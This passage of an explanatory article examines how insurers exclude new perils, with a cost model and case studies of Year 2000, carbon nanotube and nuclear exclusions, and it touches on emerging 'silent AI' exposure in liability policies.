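# Insurance exclusions before and after major losses: nuclear, terrorism, disease, cyber and AI

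## How insurers withdraw cover from a new peril

An insurance exclusion is policy wording that removes cover for a named cause or kind of loss. Insurers call a cause of loss a peril. Most commercial property policies cover fire and windstorm and exclude war. Since the 1950s insurers have added exclusions for nuclear accidents, terrorism, communicable disease, cyberattacks and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The timing has varied a good deal. Insurers excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies before a reactor had cost them much. They covered terrorism until the attacks of 11 September 2001, then excluded it within months.

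When insurers exclude a peril, the loss falls on the business that suffers it, on its lenders and customers, or on the state, unless something replaces the lost cover. The replacement may be a pool, in which insurers jointly cover a peril that they will not cover alone. It may also be a government backstop, a public promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover. Whether insurers withdraw before or after the first disaster affects how much time there is to set up a replacement.

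### Why a new danger starts out covered

A named-perils policy covers only the causes of loss it lists, while an all-risks policy covers every cause except those it lists. The standard US property form, as quoted by the law firm Robins Kaplan, covers "risks of direct physical loss" unless the form excludes or limits them. NC OSFM, the office of North Carolina's state fire marshal, publishes a policy with almost the same wording.

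An all-risks policy can cover a danger that nobody at the insurer had thought of. In *United States Dredging Corp. v Lexington Ins. Co.*, a New York appellate court restated the rule that, misconduct and fraud aside, an all-risks insurer pays for every loss the policy does not expressly exclude. The type of policy also affects who must prove the cause of a loss. In a federal appeals ruling that JD Supra's *Hybrid Property Policies* describes, the policyholder had only to show an all-risks policy and a loss, and the insurer then had to prove that an excluded peril was the cause. Under a named-perils policy, the policyholder must prove that a listed peril did the damage. The word "physical" is a major limit on all-risks cover, because a new danger that costs a business money without damaging its property may fall outside the policy even without an exclusion.

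Liability insurance is just as open-ended. A commercial general liability policy pays what a business owes to other people for injuring them or damaging their property. Justice Stanley Mosk, in *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's of London v. Superior Court*, described the typical promise: the insurer pays whatever damages the law obliges the policyholder to pay for harm within the coverage. The technology that caused the harm hardly matters. According to PropertyCasualty360's *History of the CGL Policy* (2017), the 1973 edition of the standard US form was extremely broad and stayed in use longer than any edition before it. An insurer generally needs a new clause to exclude a new peril, because it can't count on an old exclusion to apply. In *MacKinnon v. Truck Ins. Exch* (2003), a dispute over whether a pollution exclusion applied to a landlord's use of pesticides, the California Supreme Court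 required an exclusion to be conspicuous, plain and clear.

Until an insurer writes an exclusion for a new peril, the policyholder has silent cover, which exists only because the policy neither mentions nor excludes the peril. Affirmative cover is cover that the policy expressly grants. Terrorism was silent cover in the United States for decades. Woodall told Congress in *Terrorism Insurance* (2002) that before the 2001 attacks, most property and casualty policies covered terrorism under their general provisions, usually at no separately stated premium. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) applies the same idea to "silent AI" and finds it in professional indemnity, public liability, cyber, and directors' and officers' policies.

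Silent cover is a problem for the insurer because it has not charged for the peril or measured its exposure, and may not even know that the exposure exists. Insurance Times quotes a July 2026 report by the cyber-risk firm Kynd, which described silent AI as forming "one undeclared tool at a time" while businesses adopt AI faster than they disclose it. The worse danger is accumulation, meaning exposure to one event through many policies. Regulation Tomorrow notes that a small number of AI model providers supply a broad range of insured businesses. A fault at one provider could produce claims under policies that underwriters had priced as unrelated.

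### From the treaty to the policy

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, and the withdrawal of cover for a peril often starts there. Under a reinsurance treaty, a reinsurer takes a share of a whole class of an insurer's policies. Treaties usually run for a year. Many renew on 1 January, and the International Risk Management Institute (IRMI) describes 1 July as another major renewal date. According to Woodall, about 70 percent of the annual reinsurance contracts in force on 11 September 2001 were due to expire on the following 1 January. Because so many treaties renew together, a change in what reinsurers are willing to cover can affect most of a market on one day.

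When a reinsurance treaty starts to exclude a peril, the insurer must either carry that peril alone or exclude it from its customers' policies. Changing those policies takes time, because the insurer usually cannot rewrite a policy partway through its term. Suppose a treaty covers losses that happen during the calendar year, and the reinsurer excludes a peril from 1 January. A one-year factory policy sold on 1 December without the exclusion still has eleven months to run, and the insurer has no reinsurance for that peril during those months. This is one reason insurers want exclusion wording ready before the treaty date.

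Some insurers draft their own policy wording. Many in the United States take it from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO was formed in 1971 through the merger of dozens of state and regional bureaus, and Insurance Journal's *How Do You Know If It's an ISO Policy Form?* (2024) calls it the national standard setter for policy language. Many insurers use ISO's forms unaltered, usually with their own endorsements, which are documents attached to a policy that change its terms, often by adding an exclusion. Others do not subscribe but use language that is very close to ISO's and sometimes identical. According to Verisk's *ISO's Policy Forms* (2019), ISO drafts the forms and endorsements, sends insurers circulars with advance notice and explanations, and files the forms with regulators on an insurer's behalf. By Verisk's count, ISO revised or introduced 1,150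 forms and made more than 2,250 filings in a single year.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act generally exempts competing US insurers from federal antitrust law when they agree on what they will not cover. The legal handbook chapter *Policy Form Standardization* ties this exemption to state law, which must, for example, require the filing and review of forms or permit insurers to work on them jointly. In London, the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) does comparable drafting. It publishes model clauses, and underwriters decide whether to put them in their contracts.

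In the United States, state rules then determine when an insurer can use the clause. *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), a chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, shows that most states require prior approval, which means that the insurance department must approve a form before anyone uses it. Approval is often automatic if the department does not disapprove the form within a set period, such as 30 days in New York or 90 days in North Carolina. Under "file and use", an insurer must file the form first but needs no specific approval, though the department can disapprove it later. Under "use and file", the insurer can start using the form before filing it, but must file within a set period, which is 15 days for commercial policies in Tennessee. South Dakota exempts commercial forms altogether. Several prior-approval states, including Pennsylvania and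 Virginia, waive the requirement for large commercial buyers, so insurers can apply a new exclusion to the biggest companies before they apply it to small ones.

According to Woodall, a regulator reviewing a new exclusion wants to keep consumers protected against insurable risks but also has a duty not to force insurers into risks that could make them insolvent. In the winter of 2001–02, California and New York rejected ISO's terrorism exclusion. Forty-five states approved it, but some of them allowed its use only if the insurer first documented a lack of reinsurance.

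Surplus-lines insurers, which lack a full state licence and cover risks that licensed ("admitted") insurers decline, can generally avoid this procedure. According to the NAIC's *Surplus Lines Producer Licenses* (2025), their rates and policy forms are generally not regulated, so they can add an exclusion as soon as a buyer accepts it. If a surplus-lines insurer fails, however, no state guaranty fund pays the claims. Most states therefore require the broker to search the admitted market first, and the most common standard is three refusals. Federal law lets the broker skip the search if the buyer requests this in writing, has a qualified risk manager, pays more than $100,000 a year in premiums and passes one of several size tests.

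*The 2025 Surplus Lines Industry* (Daleo and Wilson, 2026) puts US surplus lines premiums for 2025 at $143.3 billion, which is 12 percent of all US property and casualty premiums and more than three times the 2016 figure. Liability was the largest line, at $63.7 billion. Lloyd's syndicates wrote $24.1 billion of the total, so an LMA clause can enter American policies without state form review. New cover also tends to start in the surplus lines market. The NAIC's *Surplus Lines* (2025) explains that products for novel risks lack a loss history and are hard to price by ordinary actuarial methods, and that they may move to the admitted market once the data exist. Anyone who watches only state filings will therefore miss early exclusions as well as early new cover.

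In the last step, the individual insurer decides whether to attach the endorsement when a policy comes up for renewal. It may leave out an approved clause because its own reinsurance treaty still covers the peril, because it prefers its own wording, or because it wants the exclusion only for certain trades. Above all, it may fear losing the customer. In a soft market, capital is plentiful, prices fall and insurers compete by offering broad terms, so a broker can take the account to a rival whose policy lacks the exclusion. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* reports that AI exposure is building up in liability books just as the market softens. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* dates ISO's generative AI exclusion for general liability policies to January 2026, but that date doesn't show how many policies carry the clause.

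### Other ways to cut exposure

Exclusion is the most drastic way to limit cover for a new peril. Suppose a new peril does $20 million of damage to a warehouse insured for $50 million, ignoring any deductible. An insurer that has only tripled the premium still pays $20 million. If it has added a $2 million sublimit, a cap on one kind of loss within the policy, it pays $2 million. If it has excluded the peril, it pays nothing, unless it sold back $10 million of cover for a separate premium, in which case it pays $10 million.

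Insurers commonly use several of these measures at once. During the US liability crisis of the mid-1980s they widened exclusions, lowered limits and raised deductibles while general liability premiums roughly tripled, from about $6.5 billion in 1984 to $19.5 billion in 1987. In early 2002 Woodall found higher prices and terrorism exclusions alongside a new market in separately sold terrorism cover. Before the September 11 attacks, forecasters had expected prices in most commercial lines to rise 10 to 15 percent for 2002; the average increase afterwards was about 30 percent. A price rise of that kind leaves cover unchanged for buyers who can afford it. Lower limits are closer to an exclusion because they reduce capacity, the largest amount that insurers will put at risk on one insured, event or peril, and a small enough sublimit has practically the same effect as an exclusion.

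Some of the narrowing of cover is hard to see from outside, and a count of exclusions would miss it. Fenwick warns policyholders that insurers are reducing AI cover through revised base forms, tighter definitions and application questions, often without a clause that anyone would label an AI exclusion.

The same count can also exaggerate a withdrawal, because insurers often exclude a peril so that they can cover it explicitly. Insurance Day recounts that cyber underwriters first excluded the exposure they did not want, then added it back through affirmative cover. Insurers may also wait for government support before they sell cover again. Eight days after President George W. Bush signed a federal terrorism backstop in November 2002, ISO (2002) filed forms with which insurers could sell terrorism cover again. Other insurers extend existing policies to the new peril without excluding it first.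 The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, lists such extensions among early responses to generative AI. However, Fenwick points out that affirmative wording that lists particular scenarios may cover less than a policy that did not mention the peril.

### Before the loss or after it

Insurers may exclude a peril before it has caused a major insured loss (anticipatory withdrawal) or because of one that has already happened (loss-driven withdrawal). Three dates are enough to tell the two apart in most cases, though determining each date takes some judgement.

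The date of the first credible warning is when a regulator, reinsurer, industry body or other source that insurers take seriously first said publicly that the peril could cause large insured losses. The warning has to be one that underwriters could reasonably have acted on, because after any disaster you can find someone who foresaw it.

Identifying the first major insured loss requires a measure of size that does not depend on how insurers reacted. Otherwise every loss that led to an exclusion counts as "major" by definition, and the test is circular. A loss can be compared with premiums in the affected class or with earlier catastrophes. IRMI reported early estimates of $30 billion to $70 billion for 11 September, against $19 billion for Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the next largest loss. By that comparison 11 September was clearly major, but many other losses are harder to classify.

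General exclusion is the date from which insurers attach the exclusion to most policies in the class. Hardly anyone collects data on this, so the date of a treaty renewal or the date a standard form took effect is usually used instead. The substitute date is too early where insurers do not use the form.

If general exclusion came before the major loss, or no such loss has occurred, the withdrawal was anticipatory. If it came after the loss, the withdrawal was probably loss-driven, though sequence alone does not prove cause. The time between the warning and the general exclusion is how long insurers kept giving silent cover after they had reason to know about the risk. The dates of the warning, the exclusion and the loss can differ between countries and classes of insurance, so one peril may have more than one set of dates.

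Insurers seem to have withdrawn cover more often after major losses than before them. In a 2022 article on insurance after COVID-19, Kenneth Abraham and Tom Baker examined a series of developments in American history and found that each led directly to later changes in insurance. But they chose developments that had profoundly influenced insurance, so we cannot tell from their list how often insurers acted before a loss.

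The difference between anticipatory and reactive exclusions is one of degree, because insurers rarely exclude a peril they have only imagined. A modest claim may first show that their policies cover it, or a near miss may show how large the losses could have been. An insurer that excludes a peril after a $20 million claim but before a $20 billion one is reacting to the claim and anticipating the catastrophe. A single endorsement can combine both kinds of exclusion. ISO's terrorism clause followed the enormous losses of the September 11 attacks, but its stricter terms for nuclear, chemical and biological attacks came, according to IRMI, from the anthrax incidents that autumn and from fear of what terrorists might obtain next.

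## Why insurers usually wait for a loss, and what makes them act earlier

Excluding a new peril protects an insurer from a loss that may never come, but it may drive customers away. An insurer that keeps covering the peril keeps those customers but risks the loss. A simple model shows how insurers can accept that risk for decades and then exclude the peril within weeks.

### A model of the decision

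The model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. An insurer excludes a peril when

pL + kM > c

Here p is the insurer's estimate of the probability that the peril strikes in a given year, and L is the loss it expects to pay if that happens, so pL is the average yearly cost of claims. M is the capital the insurer holds against the peril, and k is the yearly cost of each dollar of that capital. On the other side, c is the yearly profit the insurer would lose to rivals that keep the cover. In this model, the cover is silent, so the insurer collects no premium for it.

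Before any disaster, the insurer puts p at 0.2 percent and L at $500 million, which makes expected claims $1 million a year. The insurer doesn't see the peril as a threat to the company, so M is zero. Excluding the peril would cost $8 million a year in lost business, more than the $1 million in expected claims it would avoid, so the insurer keeps the cover.

After a disaster, the insurer raises p to 1 percent, which raises expected claims to $5 million. It now holds $500 million of capital in case of a repeat, at a cost of 8 percent, or $40 million a year. Its rivals are excluding the peril too, so c falls to $1 million. Covering the peril would cost $45 million and excluding it would cost $1 million, so the insurer excludes it.

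Changing one term at a time shows which of them matter most:

| What changes | Expected claims (pL) | Cost of capital (kM) | Profit lost to rivals (c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $1m | $0 | $8m | Keep |
| Only p rises, to 1% | $5m | $0 | $8m | Keep |
| Only M rises, to $500m | $1m | $40m | $8m | Exclude |
| Only c falls, to $1m | $1m | $0 | $1m | Exactly balanced |
| All three | $5m | $40m | $1m | Exclude |

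With M at zero and c at $8 million, p would have to exceed 1.6 percent, eight times the first estimate, before the insurer acted, so a fivefold rise in the estimated probability isn't enough by itself. Counting the capital is enough, even with p still at 0.2 percent, provided M exceeds $87.5 million. M is probably below the full $500 million, because an insurer's capital backs many perils that rarely strike together, and one more peril may need much less.

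So the wait depends heavily on M being zero. If the insurer in the example had held capital against the peril from the start, it would have excluded the peril or charged for it then.

### Why a disaster moves the whole market at once

Every insurer sees the same disaster and revises p in the same month. Reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators then ask each insurer how much it could lose next time, which forces them all to count M. The term c also changes, because it depends on what other insurers do.

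Suppose insurers have become more worried about a peril, but not enough to factor in capital. If p is 0.6 percent, expected claims are $3 million. While rivals keep the cover, excluding the peril costs an insurer $8 million, more than the claims it would avoid, so each insurer keeps it. If all the rivals excluded the peril, excluding it would cost only $1 million, and each insurer would do the same. Either situation can last. Insurers may all be uneasy about a peril and still cover it year after year, because the first to exclude it would bear the $8 million cost. After a disaster, each insurer can guess what the others are about to do, and the penalty for going first mostly disappears.

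The best evidence on capital comes from reinsurance prices. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) tests two explanations of why these prices jump after a catastrophe. One is that the loss uses up reinsurers' capital, which is expensive to replace, so they offer less cover of every kind and charge more for it. The other is that people learn that the peril is worse than they had thought. The paper separates the two by looking at the prices of contracts that have little to do with the disaster. For example, people learn little about winter freezes in New England from a hurricane in Florida. If prices rise because of learning, freeze cover should cost about the same as before, but if they rise because capital is short, it should become more expensive too.

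Froot and O'Connell studied the US catastrophe reinsurance contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter arranged between 1970 and 1994. They measured price as the premium per dollar of expected claims, which they estimated by running each contract through about 1,250 simulated years of hurricanes, earthquakes, fires and storms. After allowing for exposure, they found that a $10 billion catastrophe raised average prices by 19 to 40 percent and cut the quantity of reinsurance bought by 5 to 16 percent. In one version of the estimate, prices rose by about 19 percent across the board, and an insurer that held the entire market in the stricken region paid only about 4 percent more than that. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, prices rose most on the contracts least exposed to hurricanes. A shortage of capital would produce this pattern, while learning about the risk explains it poorly. *On The Pricing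 of Intermediated Risks*, a related paper by Froot and O'Connell, found that reinsurance generally costs more than its fair value, especially after large events, and that reinsurers' high cost of capital is an important reason.

In the model, a catastrophe raises k for every peril, so a bad hurricane season could push insurers to exclude a peril unrelated to hurricanes. This can only happen with perils that insurers have already begun to count, because a higher k makes no difference while M is zero.

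*The Catastrophic Effects of Natural Disasters on Insurance Markets* (Viscusi and Born, 2006) uses data on US homeowners' insurers by company, state and year from 1984 to 2004. It examines the twenty costliest natural catastrophes of the period, with insured losses from $1.7 billion to $21.5 billion in 2004 dollars. A catastrophe of this size reduced the number of homeowners' insurers in a state by 11 a year later. In states without strict rate regulation, the number fell by 22 over two years, while strict regulation offset most of the fall. Viscusi and Born suggest that insurers in strictly regulated states may fear that leaving would endanger their right to sell other kinds of insurance there. Insurers with a lot of homeowners' business in a state were also less likely to leave after a catastrophe. Both findings fit the term c, under which insurers stay longer when they have more to lose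 by withdrawing.

The two studies disagree about how much insurers learn from catastrophes. Viscusi and Born conclude that insurers revised their view of the risk, reasoning that if insurers had fully anticipated the catastrophes, they would already have included them in their prices and few would have left. Froot and O'Connell found that learning had only a small effect. The capital explanation has better support because Froot and O'Connell's design separates learning from a shortage of capital, which a count of departing insurers can't do. However, both studies cover familiar natural perils, and they examine prices and exits rather than exclusions. Insurers would probably learn more from the first disaster caused by a peril with no loss record than from another hurricane.

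### Insurers dislike unknown odds

Insurers might be expected to exclude a peril early if they can't estimate its probability, and there is good evidence that people in insurance dislike such perils. *Insurer ambiguity and market failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports surveys in which actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers priced hypothetical risks. Some versions of a question gave a firm probability, and others gave an ambiguous one. For underwriters, the ambiguous version gave the same best estimate but added a warning that experts disagreed widely about it. Someone who charges more for the ambiguous version is "ambiguity averse".

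In the first survey, 463 of 1,165 actuaries sent back valid answers. One question concerned a warranty covering 100,000 computer components, each costing $100 to repair. At a failure probability of 1 percent, the fair premium is $1 a unit. When failures were independent, the median actuary wanted about $1.05 if the probability was firm and $2 if it was ambiguous. When all the components would fail together or not at all, the medians were about $1.22 and $11. Ambiguity raised premiums most when it was combined with accumulation. Each of these medians rests on only 14 to 22 answers. Six other actuaries, all shown an ambiguous version, refused to insure the risk.

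Underwriters reacted less strongly. Kunreuther and colleagues wrote to 190 insurance companies and got 171 questionnaires back from 43 of them. One question involved a leaking underground tank with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss, which makes the expected claim $10,000. The underwriters' average price was about $17,500 when both the probability and the size of the loss were firm, and about $32,300 when neither was. Reinsurers' price for covering a defective batch of products doubled under the same change, but only 9 percent of the 1,390 people who received that questionnaire gave a valid response.

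Because so few replied, the researchers also interviewed reinsurance underwriters. The underwriters said they would probably still cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, perhaps at a higher price. But if they suspected they were missing an important fact, they tended to refuse at any price. One reason is adverse selection, since the customers most eager to buy may be those who know they are likely to claim.

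These results make it harder to explain why insurers usually wait for a loss, since a new peril is most ambiguous before it has caused any. The median actuary charged eleven times expected claims to insure components that fail together. If the insurer in the model did the same, its $1 million in expected claims would become a price of about $11 million, and it would exclude the peril without any disaster, though the underwriters' smaller markup would not be enough to make it do so.

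The design of the surveys probably explains this. In each questionnaire, respondents had to price a named risk. An underwriter renewing a factory's all-risks policy isn't asked to price a peril that the policy doesn't mention. Survey respondents also didn't have to compete with a rival offering the same cover for free. Ambiguity aversion therefore explains how sharply insurers react once somebody raises a risk better than it explains when somebody will raise it.

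### What can change without a disaster

A regulator or rating agency can prompt insurers to act early by asking them to add up their exposure to one event. M is then no longer zero, which was enough in the example. A large loss elsewhere can raise k. The estimate p can change because of a scientific warning, a run of small claims or a resemblance to an earlier disaster. L can grow as more policyholders come to depend on the same supplier, but this prompts an insurer to act only if it notices.

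Reinsurers can change several terms at once. A new exclusion in an insurer's reinsurance treaty raises L and probably M. If the insurer's rivals buy from the same reinsurers, they face the same exclusion, so c falls.

A standard exclusion form also lowers c, because it gives competing insurers the same wording at about the same time. A separate source of cover, such as the nuclear pools of the 1950s, lowers c too, because customers can buy the missing cover without changing their ordinary insurer. A soft market raises c, which may slow the spread of AI exclusions.

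### Perhaps waiting is just sensible

On a less flattering view, many early exclusions are mistakes, because many feared dangers cause few losses. An insurer that excluded each one would annoy its customers and give up business needlessly. Since most policies last a year, it can usually wait and add the exclusion at the next renewal. On this view, p was low before the disaster because the peril really was unlikely.

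Some of the evidence from the surveys supports this. Kunreuther and colleagues noted in 1993 that earthquake insurance had been profitable to date, though most insurers were reluctant to provide it widely. They also cited an estimate that state funds for underground tanks charged about a tenth of what commercial insurers would. Neither example is conclusive. The state funds drew on fuel taxes and may have charged too little. Insurance against a rare peril can look profitable until a major loss occurs, and the Northridge earthquake struck California in January 1994, costing insurers $17.8 billion in 2004 dollars, according to figures in Viscusi and Born.

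For the same reason, an exclusion wasn't necessarily wrong just because the feared loss never happened. A loss with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 90 percent chance of not happening in ten years. To judge the exclusion fairly, we have to consider what the insurer knew at the time and what the exclusion cost it.

The case for waiting is also stronger for fires and computer failures than for diseases that develop slowly. With a fire or a computer failure, an insurer that waits is exposed through the policies in force at the time. A slowly developing disease can lead to claims under liability policies that the insurer sold many years earlier, and it can no longer add exclusions to those. Even where p really is low, that doesn't justify leaving M at zero, because an unlikely disaster can still bankrupt the insurer.

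Two early exclusions make a useful test, because in both cases insurers acted before a major loss and the loss then failed to appear.

### The Year 2000 exclusions

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and could read 2000 as 1900. Nobody knew how many would fail on 1 January 2000, or how the failures would affect factories, hospitals and heating systems. For insurers it was an extreme case of accumulation, because every policyholder would reach the date at once. An actuarial firm put the possible cost to US property and casualty insurers at $15 billion to $35 billion, including legal expenses, and the top of that range is well above the cost of Hurricane Andrew. Other estimates were far higher. James (2025), in *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance at the Dawn of the Millenium*, recalls one of a trillion dollars in claims, litigation and expenses, against an industry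 of under $400 billion.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) had exclusions ready about two years before 2000. In early 1998, Kowatch's *ISO Form & Endorsement Changes* listed four optional Year 2000 endorsements for general liability policies, two of them exclusions. ISO also drafted an exclusion for commercial property policies. By the spring of 1999, every state had approved some of its exclusions for commercial insurance, according to *Year 2000* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Another ISO form, *Year 2000 Computer-Related and Other Electronic Problems* (1998), let an insurer restore part of the cover for listed locations, operations, products or services.

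Insurers did all this with M still close to zero. They couldn't estimate their Year 2000 liabilities, so they couldn't set aside reserves for them. GAO's second *Year 2000* report (1999) records that, as late as October 1999, the rating companies had not factored these liabilities into their ratings. So the capital term, which mattered most in the example, can't explain the exclusions, but expected claims may. Most perils might strike in any year or never, but this one had a known date, so an insurer that was far from sure of trouble could still put p for the coming policy year well above the 1.6 percent that justifies an exclusion when M is zero.

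The date also gave every insurer the same deadline, and a common form was available, but competition held some insurers back. A commercial insurer told GAO that it had lost accounts to a rival willing to leave the exclusion out. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law Bulletin*, written before 2000, noted that insurers were using the exclusions unevenly and that a business might escape one by changing insurers. The model leaves out another reason some insurers held back. If an insurer adds an exclusion, a court may conclude that the policy previously covered the peril. According to GAO, some insurers avoided the exclusions for this reason and maintained that their policies had never covered direct Year 2000 losses.

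State regulators also influenced how insurers used Year 2000 exclusions. FindLaw's bulletin reports that most states approved ISO's property exclusion, and that many required insurers that adopted it to apply it to the standard business policy. Regulators were more cautious about liability exclusions. Under the Texas Department of Insurance's *Year 2000 Coverage and Endorsements* (1998), an insurer could not put the exclusion in all its liability policies and had to say which businesses it was targeting and why. The rules were stricter for shops, hotels, churches and schools, while large companies were exempt. The Kansas Insurance Department's *Year 2000 Exclusion Endorsements* (1998) required insurers to assess each customer individually and advised against excluding one that had shown its systems were ready. Rules like these protect careful policyholders, but they also make it harder for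 insurers to act together, because one insurer may apply the exclusion to a customer when another does not.

Charging for the peril proved difficult. James recounts that the insurer AIG began to sell Year 2000 cover in early 1997, and that one buyer, Fidelity, paid $75 million for $100 million of cover. AIG had withdrawn the product by August 1998. One of its executives said the buyers were no longer people planning ahead: "You're getting desperate people." The reinsurance underwriters in the interviews worried about this kind of adverse selection.

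The Y2K disaster did not happen. Insurance Journal's *Y2K Bug Had Less Impact Than Expected* (2000) reported that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had seen no widespread damage to insurers and only a nominal number of claims. The main remaining threat was that businesses would try to recover their repair costs, arguing that insurers should pay for work that prevents a covered loss. Xerox, which had spent $167 million on upgrades, and about 18 other businesses had made such claims. Xerox lost in a New York trial court because it had notified its insurer too late (Insurance Journal, 2000). The telephone company GTE lost a similar case because of old exclusions for design defects and for property that deteriorates by its own nature, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Dodge $381M Y2K Bullet* (2003).

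Neither court needed a Year 2000 exclusion to reach its result, which gives some support to the view that the new clauses were unnecessary, at least for repair costs. The rulings are weaker evidence about injuries and damaged property, the main concern of the liability exclusions. Standard & Poor's put worldwide spending on repairs at about $200 billion, and nobody can know what the claims would have been without it. The false alarm, if it was one, was also short. The Missouri Department of Insurance, for example, retired its rules on Year 2000 exclusions in October 2000. An insurer that lost a few accounts gave up a modest amount of business to avoid a share of a possible $35 billion.

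### The carbon nanotube exclusion

Carbon nanotubes are microscopic cylinders of carbon that manufacturers use to strengthen materials. Some resemble asbestos fibres, which raised concern that workers who inhaled them might fall ill in the same way. Insurers had heard this warning by May 2004, when the reinsurer Swiss Re published a report on nanotechnology that Denison called groundbreaking in *Giving new meaning to the phrase "Insuring the safety of nanomaterials"*.

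In September 2008 the Continental Western Group, an American insurer, announced that it would exclude injury and damage from nanotubes and from nanotechnology "in any form" from 15 November. It wanted to remove cover for "unknown and unknowable" risks, as quoted in *Insurance Company Will Exclude Nanotubes And Nanotechnology From Coverage* (Bergeson, 2008). *First Commercial Insurance Exclusion for Nanotechnology* (Technology Law Source, 2008) reported that the company itself had drawn the comparison with asbestos.

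This resembles the kind of ambiguity that made reinsurance underwriters refuse a risk at any price. The fear of a slow disease also weakens the case for waiting, as described above. There had been no major loss and there was no sign of a capital requirement, so the company can't have calculated a large pL. But c may have been tiny. According to Insure Reinsure, the company attached the exclusion to all its business auto, garage, motor carrier, general liability and umbrella policies, and to its package policies for smaller businesses. Few garages would change insurers because of a nanotube exclusion. If c was close to zero, even a small and doubtful pL would have been enough to justify the exclusion.

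But this explanation should apply to other insurers as well. Most of them also had few nanotube makers among their customers, and they had seen the same warnings. Yet eight years later, Gallozzi and Fischette (2016), in *Evolving Insurance Coverage for Nanotechnology Risks*, found that the practice had not become widespread. The model can't account for this because it leaves out the cost of acting. Someone has to draft a clause, file it with state regulators and explain it to brokers, and the clause may suggest that older policies covered the peril. For a danger that almost nobody is asking about, those costs may outweigh pL even when no customer would leave. Insurers had no deadline or ready-made form for nanotubes, as they had for the Year 2000 problem.

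Critics thought the exclusion was a bad one. Foresight Institute's *One Insurer Excludes Nanotechnology from Policies* (2008) reprinted a newsletter in which the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group with an obvious interest, objected that nanotechnology isn't a single thing with a single risk. The objection has some force, because a clause that excludes nanotechnology "in any form" applies to many products that look nothing like asbestos. Foresight Institute's *Insurance industry looking for more data on nanotechnology risks* noted that the insurer's statement later disappeared from its website, though that doesn't show that the insurer dropped the exclusion.

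No wave of nanotube claims has followed. This is weaker evidence that the exclusion was a mistake than the quiet start to 2000 was for the year-2000 exclusions. Asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, so similar harm from nanotubes might not have shown up in the eighteen years since the exclusion was introduced.

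## Nuclear hazard: excluded before any major insured loss

American insurers began to exclude nuclear accidents from ordinary liability policies in March 1958. They had set up pools to cover reactors two years earlier, and the pools had not yet paid a claim. Customers had already been able to buy replacement cover for a year, whereas the insurer that excluded nanotubes removed cover without offering a replacement.

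### More cover than the market had

*Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, Butler's 1959 paper for actuaries, describes from inside the industry how inquiries for nuclear cover exceeded what insurers could offer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the peaceful uses of nuclear energy to private companies. Soon afterwards, the leading liability underwriters began to receive serious inquiries about limits of $50 million to $100 million, at a time when a $5 million limit was a big policy and $10 million a major operation. Butler guessed that all the liability insurers in America and abroad could together have provided $20 million or less for one customer.

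The inquiries help to explain why insurers acted so early. Customers raised the peril themselves, and they asked for so much cover that no insurer could agree without first working out how much it could afford to lose.

In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that licensed reactors, appointed a study group of insurance executives. According to Paulding's *Basic Framework of Nuclear Insurance*, the group concluded that nuclear hazards were insurable, but that only pools could provide the large limits needed. Insurers formed three pools in 1956. Stock companies, owned by shareholders, set up one for liability and another for property, and mutual companies, owned by their policyholders, set up one for both.

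To raise capacity, the stock liability pool wrote to every stock company that a standard directory listed as selling general liability insurance, and asked each one that joined to commit at least $25,000 per risk. The pool took on its first customer in March 1957. By 1959 it had 141 members and offered $46.5 million, while the mutual pool had 105 members and offered $13.5 million for liability. Roughly 70 percent of the combined $60 million came from ordinary insurers and 30 percent from reinsurers. The property pools offered another $60 million, and McClure pointed out in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (1968) that a single accident could therefore cost the pools $120 million.

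That same month the AEC published the Brookhaven report, written largely by staff of the Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated what a reactor accident might do. For the complete meltdown of a large reactor, its estimates ranged from no casualties to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, and from about $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage. Some of the experts thought the likelihood of such an accident too uncertain to put into numbers. Others shared the doubt but offered figures between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Butler admitted that he did not understand most of the report.

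With these figures, expected claims in the previous section's model are tiny. If every accident caused the full $7 billion in property damage, the average would be $70,000 a year for each reactor at the highest probability and $7 at the lowest. An insurer that looked only at average claims would have had little reason to exclude the hazard. But the pools lacked the capital for the worst case, which was more than a hundred times what they could pay.

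Congress met part of the shortfall with the Price-Anderson Act, which took effect on 2 September 1957 and which some people now propose to copy for AI. The Act required reactor operators to show that they could pay claims up to a set amount, normally by buying insurance. Above that amount, the government promised to pay up to $500 million per accident, whether the claim was against the operator or anyone else. The Act capped total liability at the sum of the two. For a large reactor with $60 million of insurance, the public could recover at most $560 million, 8 percent of Brookhaven's highest figure for property damage. If claims exceeded the cap, a court would divide the money.

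The $500 million limit on indemnity had no actuarial basis. Johnson (1990), in *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act*, traces the figure to James Ramey, executive director of the congressional committee on atomic energy. Ramey recalled it as a "cut it down the middle" compromise between industry, which wanted unlimited indemnity, and members of Congress who wanted none.

Insurers did not object to the government's promise as long as it began where their own capacity ended, but they were much less happy with how the AEC set the amount of insurance that operators had to buy. Within eight days of the Act, the AEC issued a temporary formula of $150 per kilowatt of heat output, with a minimum of $250,000. Only reactors of 400,000 kilowatts or more needed the full $60 million, and most private reactors were research reactors under 1,000 kilowatts. Butler complained that most of the pools' immediate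 customers needed about as much insurance as many people carried on their cars. In 1959 the stock liability pool expected premiums of between $500,000 and $1 million. Butler thought the pools might have closed if they had not promised Congress to cover the big reactors still to come, and if they had not also had customers without federal indemnity.

### Why the pools needed an exclusion

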